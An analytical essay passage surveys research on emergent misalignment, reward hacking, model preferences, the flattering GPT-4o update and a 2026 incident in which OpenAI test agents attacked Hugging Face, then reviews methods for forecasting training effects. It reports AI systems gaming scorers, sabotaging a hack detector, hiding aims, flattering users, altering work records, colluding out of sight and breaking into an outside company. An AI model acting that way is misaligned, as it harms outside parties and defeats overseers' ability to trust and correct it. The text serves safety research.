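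*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code wears away the earlier training that made the model behave well. It compares an open model before instruction training, after it, and after fine-tuning on insecure code. Erosion may well contribute, but two of Betley and colleagues' results are hard to explain by erosion alone. In the first, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger. It gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so the good behaviour was evidently still there the rest of the time. In the second, their insecure-code model without a trigger refused harmful requests more often than a model trained to comply with them, yet gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

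The size of the effect varies greatly between models. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment that persisted across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, with the effect concentrated at the largest sizes. Dickson found rates well under 1 per cent, though still about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. The control with a legitimate purpose also gives a weaker contrast than it first seemed to. It reduced misalignment in Dickson's data but did not remove it, and the ratings in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* did not distinguish the versions with and without that purpose at all.

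Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets that can produce it. The paper counts a change as emergent misalignment only if it appears on prompts outside the training topic, has content outside that topic, and is not just a loss of ability. A model that answers every question with broken code, for example, does not count. Measured rates also depend on which model judges the answers and where the researchers set the threshold. Two fine-tuned models can have the same rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions and still misbehave in different ways.

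Even the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave acceptable answers about four times in five, so it had no preference ranking that determined most of its choices. Before publication, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers how surprising they would find various possible outcomes, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising.

### The same cheating under different instructions

Betley and colleagues chose bad examples and trained a model to copy them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether something similar could arise in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model finds its own way to a high score. They told a pre-trained model about some ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in documents written for the purpose or in the prompt. They then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic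 had used for its own models, choosing ones where those cheats would work. One cheat made the test program stop early and report success.

As the researchers expected, the model learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. But at about the point where the cheating took hold, the model unexpectedly also got worse on every test of misalignment they ran. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in about half its responses about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims.

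The better explanation is that the model had taken on a role. Cheating had become part of how it behaved, and other traits of a dishonest agent came with it. A model that only tried to score well would have had no reason to do most of this, because nobody was rewarding sabotage or talk of harmful goals. A narrow habit of fooling test programs doesn't explain it either.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this idea by adding a line to the training prompt in some runs, saying that reward hacking was acceptable and would even help the researchers. The model still cheated in over 99 per cent of cases, but final misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The resulting models were very different, even though the score and the actions that earned it were nearly the same with and without the line. This is good evidence that the outer loss doesn't determine what a model learns. It also fits Turner's account,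 in which a reward strengthens whatever computation produced the action. That computation can be "do what the instructions allow" when the prompt permits cheating, but otherwise it has to be something closer to "cheat".

The effect of changing the framing was easier to predict than the original harm because the security-class control had already suggested it. This is progress in prediction, but it came from an earlier surprising result rather than from a theory of training.

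The researchers had also given the model standard training in good behaviour, using chat conversations. It then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Developers who tested it only in chats would have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and selected tasks that rewarded cheating, which limits how far the experiment applies to ordinary training. But later models may learn such tricks from their pre-training text or discover them unaided, and developers can't always tell which of their tasks have loopholes.

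### Do larger models have more definite preferences?

If models mostly play roles, they may have few settled preferences of their own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property, and required the models to answer A or B. They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always chose the first option would be counted as indifferent.

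They then tried to fit all of a model's choices with a single ranking. In their method, the value of each outcome $x$ varies randomly around an average $m_x$ with variance $v_x$. The model's chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$. If two outcomes' average values differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher average 84 per cent of the time. Preferences are coherent in this sense if the fitted values predict the model's choices well.

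The larger models were more coherent. They gave clearer answers more often, and the fitted values predicted their choices more accurately. Circular choices among three outcomes became rarer, falling below 1 per cent for the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results, as decision theory recommends. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

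Some of these preferences would alarm the models' developers. According to the fitted values, GPT-4o treated one life in Japan as worth about ten in the United States, and it put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. The exchange rates appeared only when the researchers combined many answers.

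Larger models also tended to give low ranks to futures in which someone had reversed their strongest preferences. This is the direction one would expect from Omohundro's 2008 argument that a goal-directed system has reason to protect its goals. However, a model can rank such a future low without acting to prevent it, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

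No one had predicted the exchange rates from the training data, but the rankings of different large models resembled one another, perhaps because companies train on much of the same text. So measurements of one large model give some idea of another's preferences, even if nobody can explain where those preferences came from.

The choices had no consequences, though. A model choosing between states of the world may be reporting what a certain character would say, and a different instruction could bring out a different character. The experiment is better evidence that large models give consistent answers than that they would work to bring about the outcomes they choose.

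### How consistent are the mistakes?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined failures instead of choices. They asked whether a model that goes wrong does so in a consistent way, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. To find out, they gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

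Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose answers vary but average out to the right one scores 1.

The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and multiple-choice questions about risky behaviour such as accepting shutdown. In every case, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate,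 but their answers varied considerably more.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of small models on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

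Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The third step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that an agent stays competent while it pursues an unintended preference. If Hägele and colleagues are right, this step is less likely to hold on long tasks.

Their measure needs care, however, when bad behaviour is rare but purposeful. Suppose an agent cheats on a task with probability $p$ and otherwise does it properly. Using squared error, one of the versions they tried, the total error is $2p$ and the variance is $2p(1-p)$, so

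$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{2p(1-p)}{2p} = 1 - p$$

An agent that cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts scores 0.99 on this measure, however carefully it plans the cheating. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers a fifth of the time, and would score 0.8 if that rate were the same for every question. It would score 0 if it always gave such answers to a fifth of the questions and never to the rest. The measure therefore shows how well someone who knows the task can predict the failure, but not whether the agent has a goal within a single attempt.

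The tasks also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues don't think their results would carry over unchanged to training with a badly chosen score. In that case, they expect most of the error to come from the gap between the score and what its designers wanted, because greater ability reduces the other sources of error but not that gap.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated answers, which hides some of the scatter that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. Suppose a model chooses $x$ over $y$ 60 per cent of the time, $y$ over $z$ 60 per cent, and $x$ over $z$ 69 per cent. A single ranking fits these averages almost perfectly. But if asked each question once, the model will give circular answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if it chose at random. Averaging isn't the whole explanation, since larger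 models also gave firmer answers. But those answers were a single letter, whereas Hägele and colleagues found the most scatter after long reasoning or many actions. So larger models do seem to have more definite preferences about short descriptions of outcomes, but it remains unclear how steadily those preferences guide long tasks.

### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more flattering. The model praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

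In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked useful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher overall if users' ratings count for 30 per cent of the total, but the flattering one does if they count for 50 per cent. A modest change in weighting can therefore reverse which answer training favours.

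This case involved little that was new to GPT-4o, which was talking to the kind of people whose ratings had trained it. The model learned a habit that the score rewarded, so the case is an example of a badly chosen score rather than of a preference that departed from a good one. There is no sign that the model was planning to gain users' approval over a longer period.

Researchers had warned of the general problem for years, but knowing that it was possible was not enough to predict that this particular update would cause it. Experiments before 2025 had shown that people sometimes rate agreeable answers above correct ones and that models trained on such ratings become more agreeable. OpenAI's own staff had discussed the risk, but the company released the update because its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. A few expert testers had said that the model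 felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test in which their assigned task was to show that they could exploit known software flaws. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and, more prominently, a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

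The two main reports differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that looked for solutions to their tasks on the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no honest solution, so they mainly wanted a general way to make the scorer accept a false result.

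On either account, the agents were trying to score well, and a mistaken belief about the scorer shaped how they went about it. They thought the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, but OpenAI ran no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had found a way to produce passing answers early on and could simply have submitted them. Agents with a fixed habit of cheating would probably have done so, but these agents spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators examined also showed a clear interest in altering those records. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated reason was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

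Yet many agents also took risks for the group. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would give the others useful information. This does not look like selfish score-seeking, and Wijk and colleagues report a general inclination to help "peers". However, some of these agents may have had little to lose. Recruiters looked for volunteers that had nearly used up their computation, and one argued that its target had already lost any chance of a valid score. The agents seem to have wanted passing scores for the group as well as for themselves, but it is hard to say how much each mattered.

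Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined the attack anyway. This is an example of what Yudkowsky and Soares have long argued, that an AI can understand what people value without acting on it.

OpenAI's report gives some idea of where the behaviour came from. The company reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Agents were also rewarded for searching their surroundings for tools they were not supposed to use, and this also became more common. OpenAI believes that some of the unauthorised teamwork grew out of legitimate training in which agents had learned to work together through an approved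 channel. If so, the agents applied a habit that was useful in training to a situation where it did harm.

Training had repeatedly rewarded smaller versions of the same conduct, so the incident does not show a preference departing from a well-chosen score. The scale was new, as was the resulting harm to an outside company. The agents had more options because they had large budgets and hundreds of collaborators. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the unauthorised communication.

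The difficulty of the task mattered even more. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, and most never found the board. But of the 533 that were active on it shortly before and during the attack, over 90 per cent soon took part. A single figure for inconsistency, averaged over all the runs, would be misleading because it would make the behaviour look rare and inconsistent when it was almost universal among agents that had found the board.

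In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave them the instructions and surrounding software it uses for its customers. The drop would not have been so large if the models had a preference strong enough to dominate in every context. The evidence fits habits and score-seeking that some contexts trigger and others suppress.

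There are reasons for caution about all these interpretations. The outside investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, far too many to read by hand in their six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. They also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover it, so the only account of that is OpenAI's own.

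People also disagree about whether anyone predicted the incident. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) called it "exactly what has been predicted", on several levels. Cotra, who had expected more to go wrong with AI than most people did and who helped write the outside report, titled her own reaction *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both reactions are reasonable. Researchers had described reward hacking, the pursuit of access and cooperation between AI systems long before, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. But no one seems to have predicted that this test would lead hundreds of agents to attack another company. OpenAI had seen early signs of the problem in the preceding weeks,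 but it resumed testing on 7 July.

### When good behaviour carried over

Good behaviour can generalise too. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose imaginary members were based on US census data. A citizens' assembly is a randomly chosen group of people who discuss an issue and try to reach a joint view. The retrained model showed less political bias, including in scenarios outside its training. The test still only used questions about which outcome the model preferred, so it provides little evidence of what the model would do as an agent.

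One trend in the main study is also encouraging. More capable models tended to rank outcomes lower if they gave an AI power through physical force, though a few capable models were exceptions. Rankings of outcomes involving other kinds of power showed no clear trend. The results would have looked different if greater capability simply brought a stronger preference for every kind of power.

The researchers at OpenAI who studied misaligned characters also found that narrow training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour could restore a misaligned model to normal. We would expect this if the model had switched roles rather than acquired a deep preference, because the helpful character would still be available. By the same reasoning, a further narrow flaw in training could bring the bad character back. Better pre-training does not seem to rule this out. According to *Emergent Misalignment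 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Tice and colleagues varied models' pre-training material, and all four versions became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

In the Hugging Face incident, at least one agent worked out what another agent was doing, judged it malicious and refused to take part, according to the report's account quoted in a LessWrong comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. It had presumably had much the same training as the agents around it. This is only one case, but it shows that whatever training had taught these models about staying within bounds had not vanished, though other tendencies outweighed it in most of the agents on the board.

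Good test results are usually harder to trust than bad ones. A model that behaves well in an unfamiliar test may have learned to behave well in unfamiliar situations, or it may have recognised the test and produced the behaviour it predicted the testers would want. Both would give the same score, but only the first would protect people once the test is over. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

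## How well can the effects of training be forecast from data?

Developers usually learn what training has done to a model by testing it afterwards. In 2026, several research groups tried to forecast the effects beforehand. They looked for patterns in the results of many training runs, rather than reasoning from a theory of inductive bias, and used those patterns to predict the results of runs they had left out of the analysis.

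### Forecasting misalignment from a dataset

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers because the training examples had only a narrow flaw. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tests whether such effects can be predicted before training. Each case combines a model, a dataset and a type of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the behaviour clearly more common.

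The researchers built over 5,000 cases from 17 models, 32 datasets of 1,000 examples each, and 16 behaviours. Ten datasets had a subtle flaw throughout, such as business advice that flatters the user or deliberately poor coding help. Six contained ordinary questions with correct answers. The other sixteen came from two public collections of training conversations, and in ten of these the researchers replaced 10 to 50 per cent of the examples with bad ones.

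To test each case, they gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions about the behaviour before and after fine-tuning. One of the four options in each question showed the bad behaviour, and the model answered every question 20 times. The behaviour counted as having emerged if the model chose the bad option more often after training, and if the increase was both statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless datasets caused in the same model.

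Chen and colleagues set aside the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and nine of the datasets. The final test used only the 426 cases that combined one of these models with one of these datasets. The behaviour emerged in 95 of them, or 22 per cent.

Their forecasting system uses four signals, all available before the fine-tuning:

- Base rate ($\alpha$): how often this behaviour emerged in the earlier training runs.
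- Coherence ($\gamma$): how consistently the dataset pushes towards this behaviour. GPT-5 explores the dataset and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns, and another language model turns the report into a score.
- Breadth ($B$): the highest coherence score that the dataset gets for any of the 16 behaviours.
- Prior tendency ($b$): how often the model already picks the bad option.

A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, combines them into a probability $p$:

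$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha + 2.40\,B - 0.50\,\gamma - 0.19\,b$$

The forecast uses each signal's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12 per cent. It rises to 48 per cent if breadth and coherence are both one standard deviation above average, and to 71 per cent if the base rate is also one standard deviation above average.

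Breadth and coherence are nearly equal in most cases, with a correlation of 0.97, so the regression uses one to adjust the other. The negative weight on coherence therefore doesn't mean that a consistent push towards a behaviour makes it less likely. Removing coherence left the accuracy practically unchanged. The large weight on breadth is more informative. A dataset that pushed strongly towards one bad behaviour usually produced several, which fits the idea from earlier experiments that narrow training can bring out a whole character.

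### How accurate the forecasts were

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy in three ways. One was AUROC, which measures ranking. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher number to a random case in which the behaviour emerged than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The system scored 0.801. Chen and colleagues also showed 17 frontier models 100 of the training examples each and asked them for forecasts directly. The best, Opus 4.6, scored 0.653.

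| Forecaster | Sees the training data? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, asked directly | Yes | 0.653 |
| Base rate of the behaviour alone | No | 0.713 |
| Base rate and prior tendency | No | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given all four signals | Yes | 0.785 |
| Regression on all four signals | Yes | 0.801 |

To measure balanced accuracy, they resampled the test so that the behaviour emerged in half the cases, then counted correct yes-or-no forecasts. Without resampling, a forecaster could score 78 per cent by always saying no. The system was right 69.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, asked directly, were right about half the time. If the system is equally accurate on both kinds of case, then among 100 typical cases it would flag about 15 of the 22 in which the behaviour emerges, miss the other 7, and raise about 24 false alarms. That is accurate enough to help decide which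 datasets to examine more closely, but not to declare a dataset safe.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the behaviour emerged and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25, and always forecasting the 22 per cent base rate scores about 0.172, which is 0.22 × 0.78. The system scored 0.134, a little over a fifth lower than the base-rate forecast.

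In the table, the base rate (how often each behaviour had emerged before) gave a better ranking than any frontier model produced by reading examples from the data. But a behaviour's base rate is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer choose between two datasets. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases with the same behaviour, the base rate alone scored exactly 0.5. Adding the model's prior tendency raised this to 0.70, and the signals from reading the data raised it to about 0.80.

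The system is much weaker at predicting how different models will react to the same dataset. The only signal that describes the model is its prior tendency, which has little weight. Yet differences in how particular models responded to particular datasets, together with noise, accounted for up to 40 per cent of the variation in outcomes in the training cases. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. More training cases of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, because accuracy levelled off after about 1,000.

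Three frontier forecasters did better when the researchers gave them a table showing how the same dataset had changed weaker models. Their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table. A model asked to forecast the effects of its own fine-tuning scored 0.448, which is worse than chance, so there was no sign that models are especially good at predicting how training will change them.

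Reading the data could also fail to reveal a harmful effect because the data may contain no bad examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting. The models then carried the same behaviour into settings where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, misaligned answers rose from between 0.6 and 3.4 per cent to between 29.2 and 51.1 per cent. On privacy, they rose from at most 2.4 per cent to between 11.9 and 31.2 per cent. To foresee this harm, an auditor would have to work out where else the model might apply what it had learned.

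### How training on one value changes others

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of transfer between values that developers want. Training for such values can have side effects. The paper cites earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

One study took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's choices. It used four open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each model on each value. Some copies were trained by supervised fine-tuning on model-written examples, and others by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. There was enough public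 data to use DPO for only 49 of the values, so the comparison covers models trained on those 49 and tested on all 66.

The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. A language model judged how far each reply supported the value in question. If $a$ is a model's average score on value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, and $a'$ is its score afterwards, the effect of the training is

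$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to a perfect score, so $G$ is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 removes half of the original score, so $G$ is −0.5.

Liu and colleagues wanted to predict these effects without doing the training. They first compared the written descriptions of the values, using a standard program that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They also had a model produce replies that supported each value and replies that opposed it, and recorded the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets. If two values produce similar differences, training on one might be expected to strengthen the other.

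Rank correlation measured how closely the similarities between values matched the observed effects of training. It is 1 if both put the pairs of values in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The similarities based on written descriptions scored only 0.05, while the best methods based on internal activity scored 0.45. No method of this type could score above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, but training on value A may strengthen value B more than training on B strengthens A.

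Two values that sound related to a person may have little to do with each other in training, so a developer who relied on their descriptions to forecast side effects would be almost guessing. Internal activity is a much better guide, but a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about 20 per cent of the variation in rank, out of a possible 79 per cent or so. A developer could use it to decide which side effects to look for first, but would miss many of them.

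The effects of training were far more similar across models than these predictions were to the actual results. When Liu and colleagues used the same training method on two different models, the effects had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.94, even across model families and sizes. A developer could therefore train a small model on a value, record the side effects, and expect a larger model to show roughly the same pattern. The similarities between values inside each model also matched closely across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Liu and colleagues regard this as initial evidence that different models organise values in a shared way, as one would expect from the idea of natural abstractions.

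Some of the agreement may arise because the models learned from the same examples for each value and took the same test, or because some values are easy to strengthen whatever the training is about. The correlation between supervised fine-tuning and DPO was only 0.58 to 0.69, lower than between any two models trained in the same way. The two methods also used different data, so it isn't clear whether the method or the data lowered the correlation. Either way, results transfer less reliably between training recipes than between models.

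### Forecasting reward hacking

Both of those studies avoided reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training data, so the forecaster has no fixed set of answers to read. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when a model learning to write code through reinforcement learning would start to cheat. They defined the onset of this reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit a loophole.

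How often a model cheated before training was not enough to predict when it would reach the onset. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it, and the same starting model reached it at very different times depending on the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task. Onset times also differed between repeated runs with identical settings, so the researchers predicted a range of times instead of a single step.

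Their simulator ignores the network's weights. For each task it keeps only the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities and then updates the probabilities according to the batch. If $S_t$ stands for all the probabilities at step $t$ and $B_t$ for the batch, the update has the simplified form

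$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, $\beta$ adds new ones, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A successful hack on one task can thus make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to real training runs.

Researchers used a simulator and ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters to predict when hacking would begin under eight new training recipes for a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average. Estimates from five real runs of each new recipe were off by 23.5 per cent, because individual runs vary so much. The simulator also ranked the recipes by risk fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85. They then used it to choose the order of the training tasks, and with the best orders the model trained nearly twice as long before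 hacking took over.

This is good evidence that the dynamics of reinforcement learning can be regular enough to forecast. However, Deng and colleagues knew what the cheating would look like. Their environments had two loopholes and a detector for each, and the new recipes used the same pool of tasks as the old ones. The simulator predicts when a known hack will spread, but it cannot represent a hack that nobody has put into its categories, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026.

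### Making a model easier to forecast

Even a well-understood failure can be hard to predict if it is rare. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot help with something dangerous. A test with a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred.

Jones and colleagues proposed a way to estimate such risks in 2025. It gives every test input a score for how close the model came to failing, and extends the trend of the highest scores. If $S(\tau)$ is the share of inputs that score above $\tau$, the method assumes that

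$$\log S(\tau) \approx a\tau + b$$

for high scores. For example, if one input in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 scores above 3, each extra point makes an input ten times rarer, so one in a million should score above 6. The forecast fails if the line bends, or if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked. In the same example, if one input in 10,000 belonged to a kind that scores 20, a test with 1,000 inputs would probably give no warning of it.

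Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecasting method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models they tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. To fix this, they change the model instead of the method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part that stands for the test and a large part that stands for real use. They then fit the line to the small part and adjust the model's weights to reduce the line's squared error on the highest scores in the large part.

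The forecast error could also fall because a model becomes more dangerous in a predictable way. In one run without a safeguard against this, the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a risk score.

In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Outer-loss training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training only to reduce leaks. Both methods made leaks far rarer. In another experiment, an agent trained by reinforcement learning had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, and layouts with many traps were rare. Outer-loss training cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for higher reward. It did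 better only when the researchers also applied a fixed correction to each forecast, which raised the factor to 52 for outer-loss training and 26 for ordinary training.

These results suggest that an agent's behaviour may be hard to forecast partly because nobody trained it to be predictable, and that developers can change this to some extent. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. Their score covered only the first piece of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. They checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

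The method still needs examples of the rare inputs during training. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on new passwords and new grids, but not on kinds of task absent from training. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

### Forecasts and wider options

The forecasting studies are evidence against a broad version of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, that training is too chaotic for anyone to foresee its effects. Researchers can already roughly forecast several effects, and these forecasts carry over to larger models and new data. But the forecasts depend on records of similar training runs, and nobody has yet explained from first principles why a dataset has the effects it does.

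The results tell us less about what happens when an agent gains many more options. Chen and colleagues tested their system on more capable models than the ones they fitted it to, but every model answered the same multiple-choice questions, so the strongest had the same four options as the weakest. The researchers also listed the 16 bad behaviours in advance, so a strange new preference, like the book's example of a chatbot that favours strings of nonsense, would not have appeared in the results.

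There is also little evidence yet that the forecasts hold for open-ended behaviour. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, before fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on it. An auditing program then held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of the model, and a second program scored how concerning the model's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The average score was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on all the examples, and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the examples left after filtering. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance.

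Liu and colleagues judged written replies, but they left out values that show up only over long conversations or when a model uses tools. They also left out values about catastrophic harm, because models refused to write the bad examples the method needs. These omitted values matter most to the argument about powerful agents.

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can predict the rare scores from the common inputs alone. The same limit applies to predicting which options an agent will prefer, because agents with different preferences that are all compatible with training can produce the same record of behaviour. A record of their internal activity might distinguish them, but only if someone has learned from other agents what to look for.

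How much this matters depends partly on how gradually agents gain new options. If abilities grow in small steps, a slightly weaker agent will already have tried most of what the next one can do, and its record will help predict the next one's behavior, much as one weaker model's results improved the forecasts for stronger models. There will be no such record for an option that no earlier agent had, such as a realistic chance to escape human control.

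## Can testing and retraining correct preferences as capabilities grow?

Developers do not have to forecast an agent's preferences perfectly if they can test each new model and correct what they find before building the next. For example, the support agent misleads users whenever its weight $w$ on solved problems is below $1 - 2/m$, where $m$ is the approval it can earn by persuasion. When $m$ is 4, any weight above 0.5 gives perfect behaviour. If the next model is slightly more persuasive and can earn 5, an agent with a weight of 0.55 starts to mislead users. The developers notice this and retrain it until its weight is above 0.6, which is high enough until a later model can earn more approval by persuasion.

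This fails if the agent's ability jumps. If $m$ goes straight from 4 to 20, the agent needs a weight of at least 0.9, and the earlier tests have shown only that its weight is above 0.5. It also fails if developers can't see the misbehaviour, or if it does so much harm that nobody is left to retrain the agent.

### Small steps and the first critical try

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for learning step by step in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022), his reply to "AGI Ruin". He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. He expects ordinary research methods to work for much of the problem, and AI systems to speed up research a great deal before any of them could overpower humanity. But he grants that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before building more powerful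 systems.

Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems can teach developers a lot. He writes on MIRI's site that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, people would find out which ideas work. In his view, most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first system that could kill everyone, using methods tested only on systems too weak to do so.

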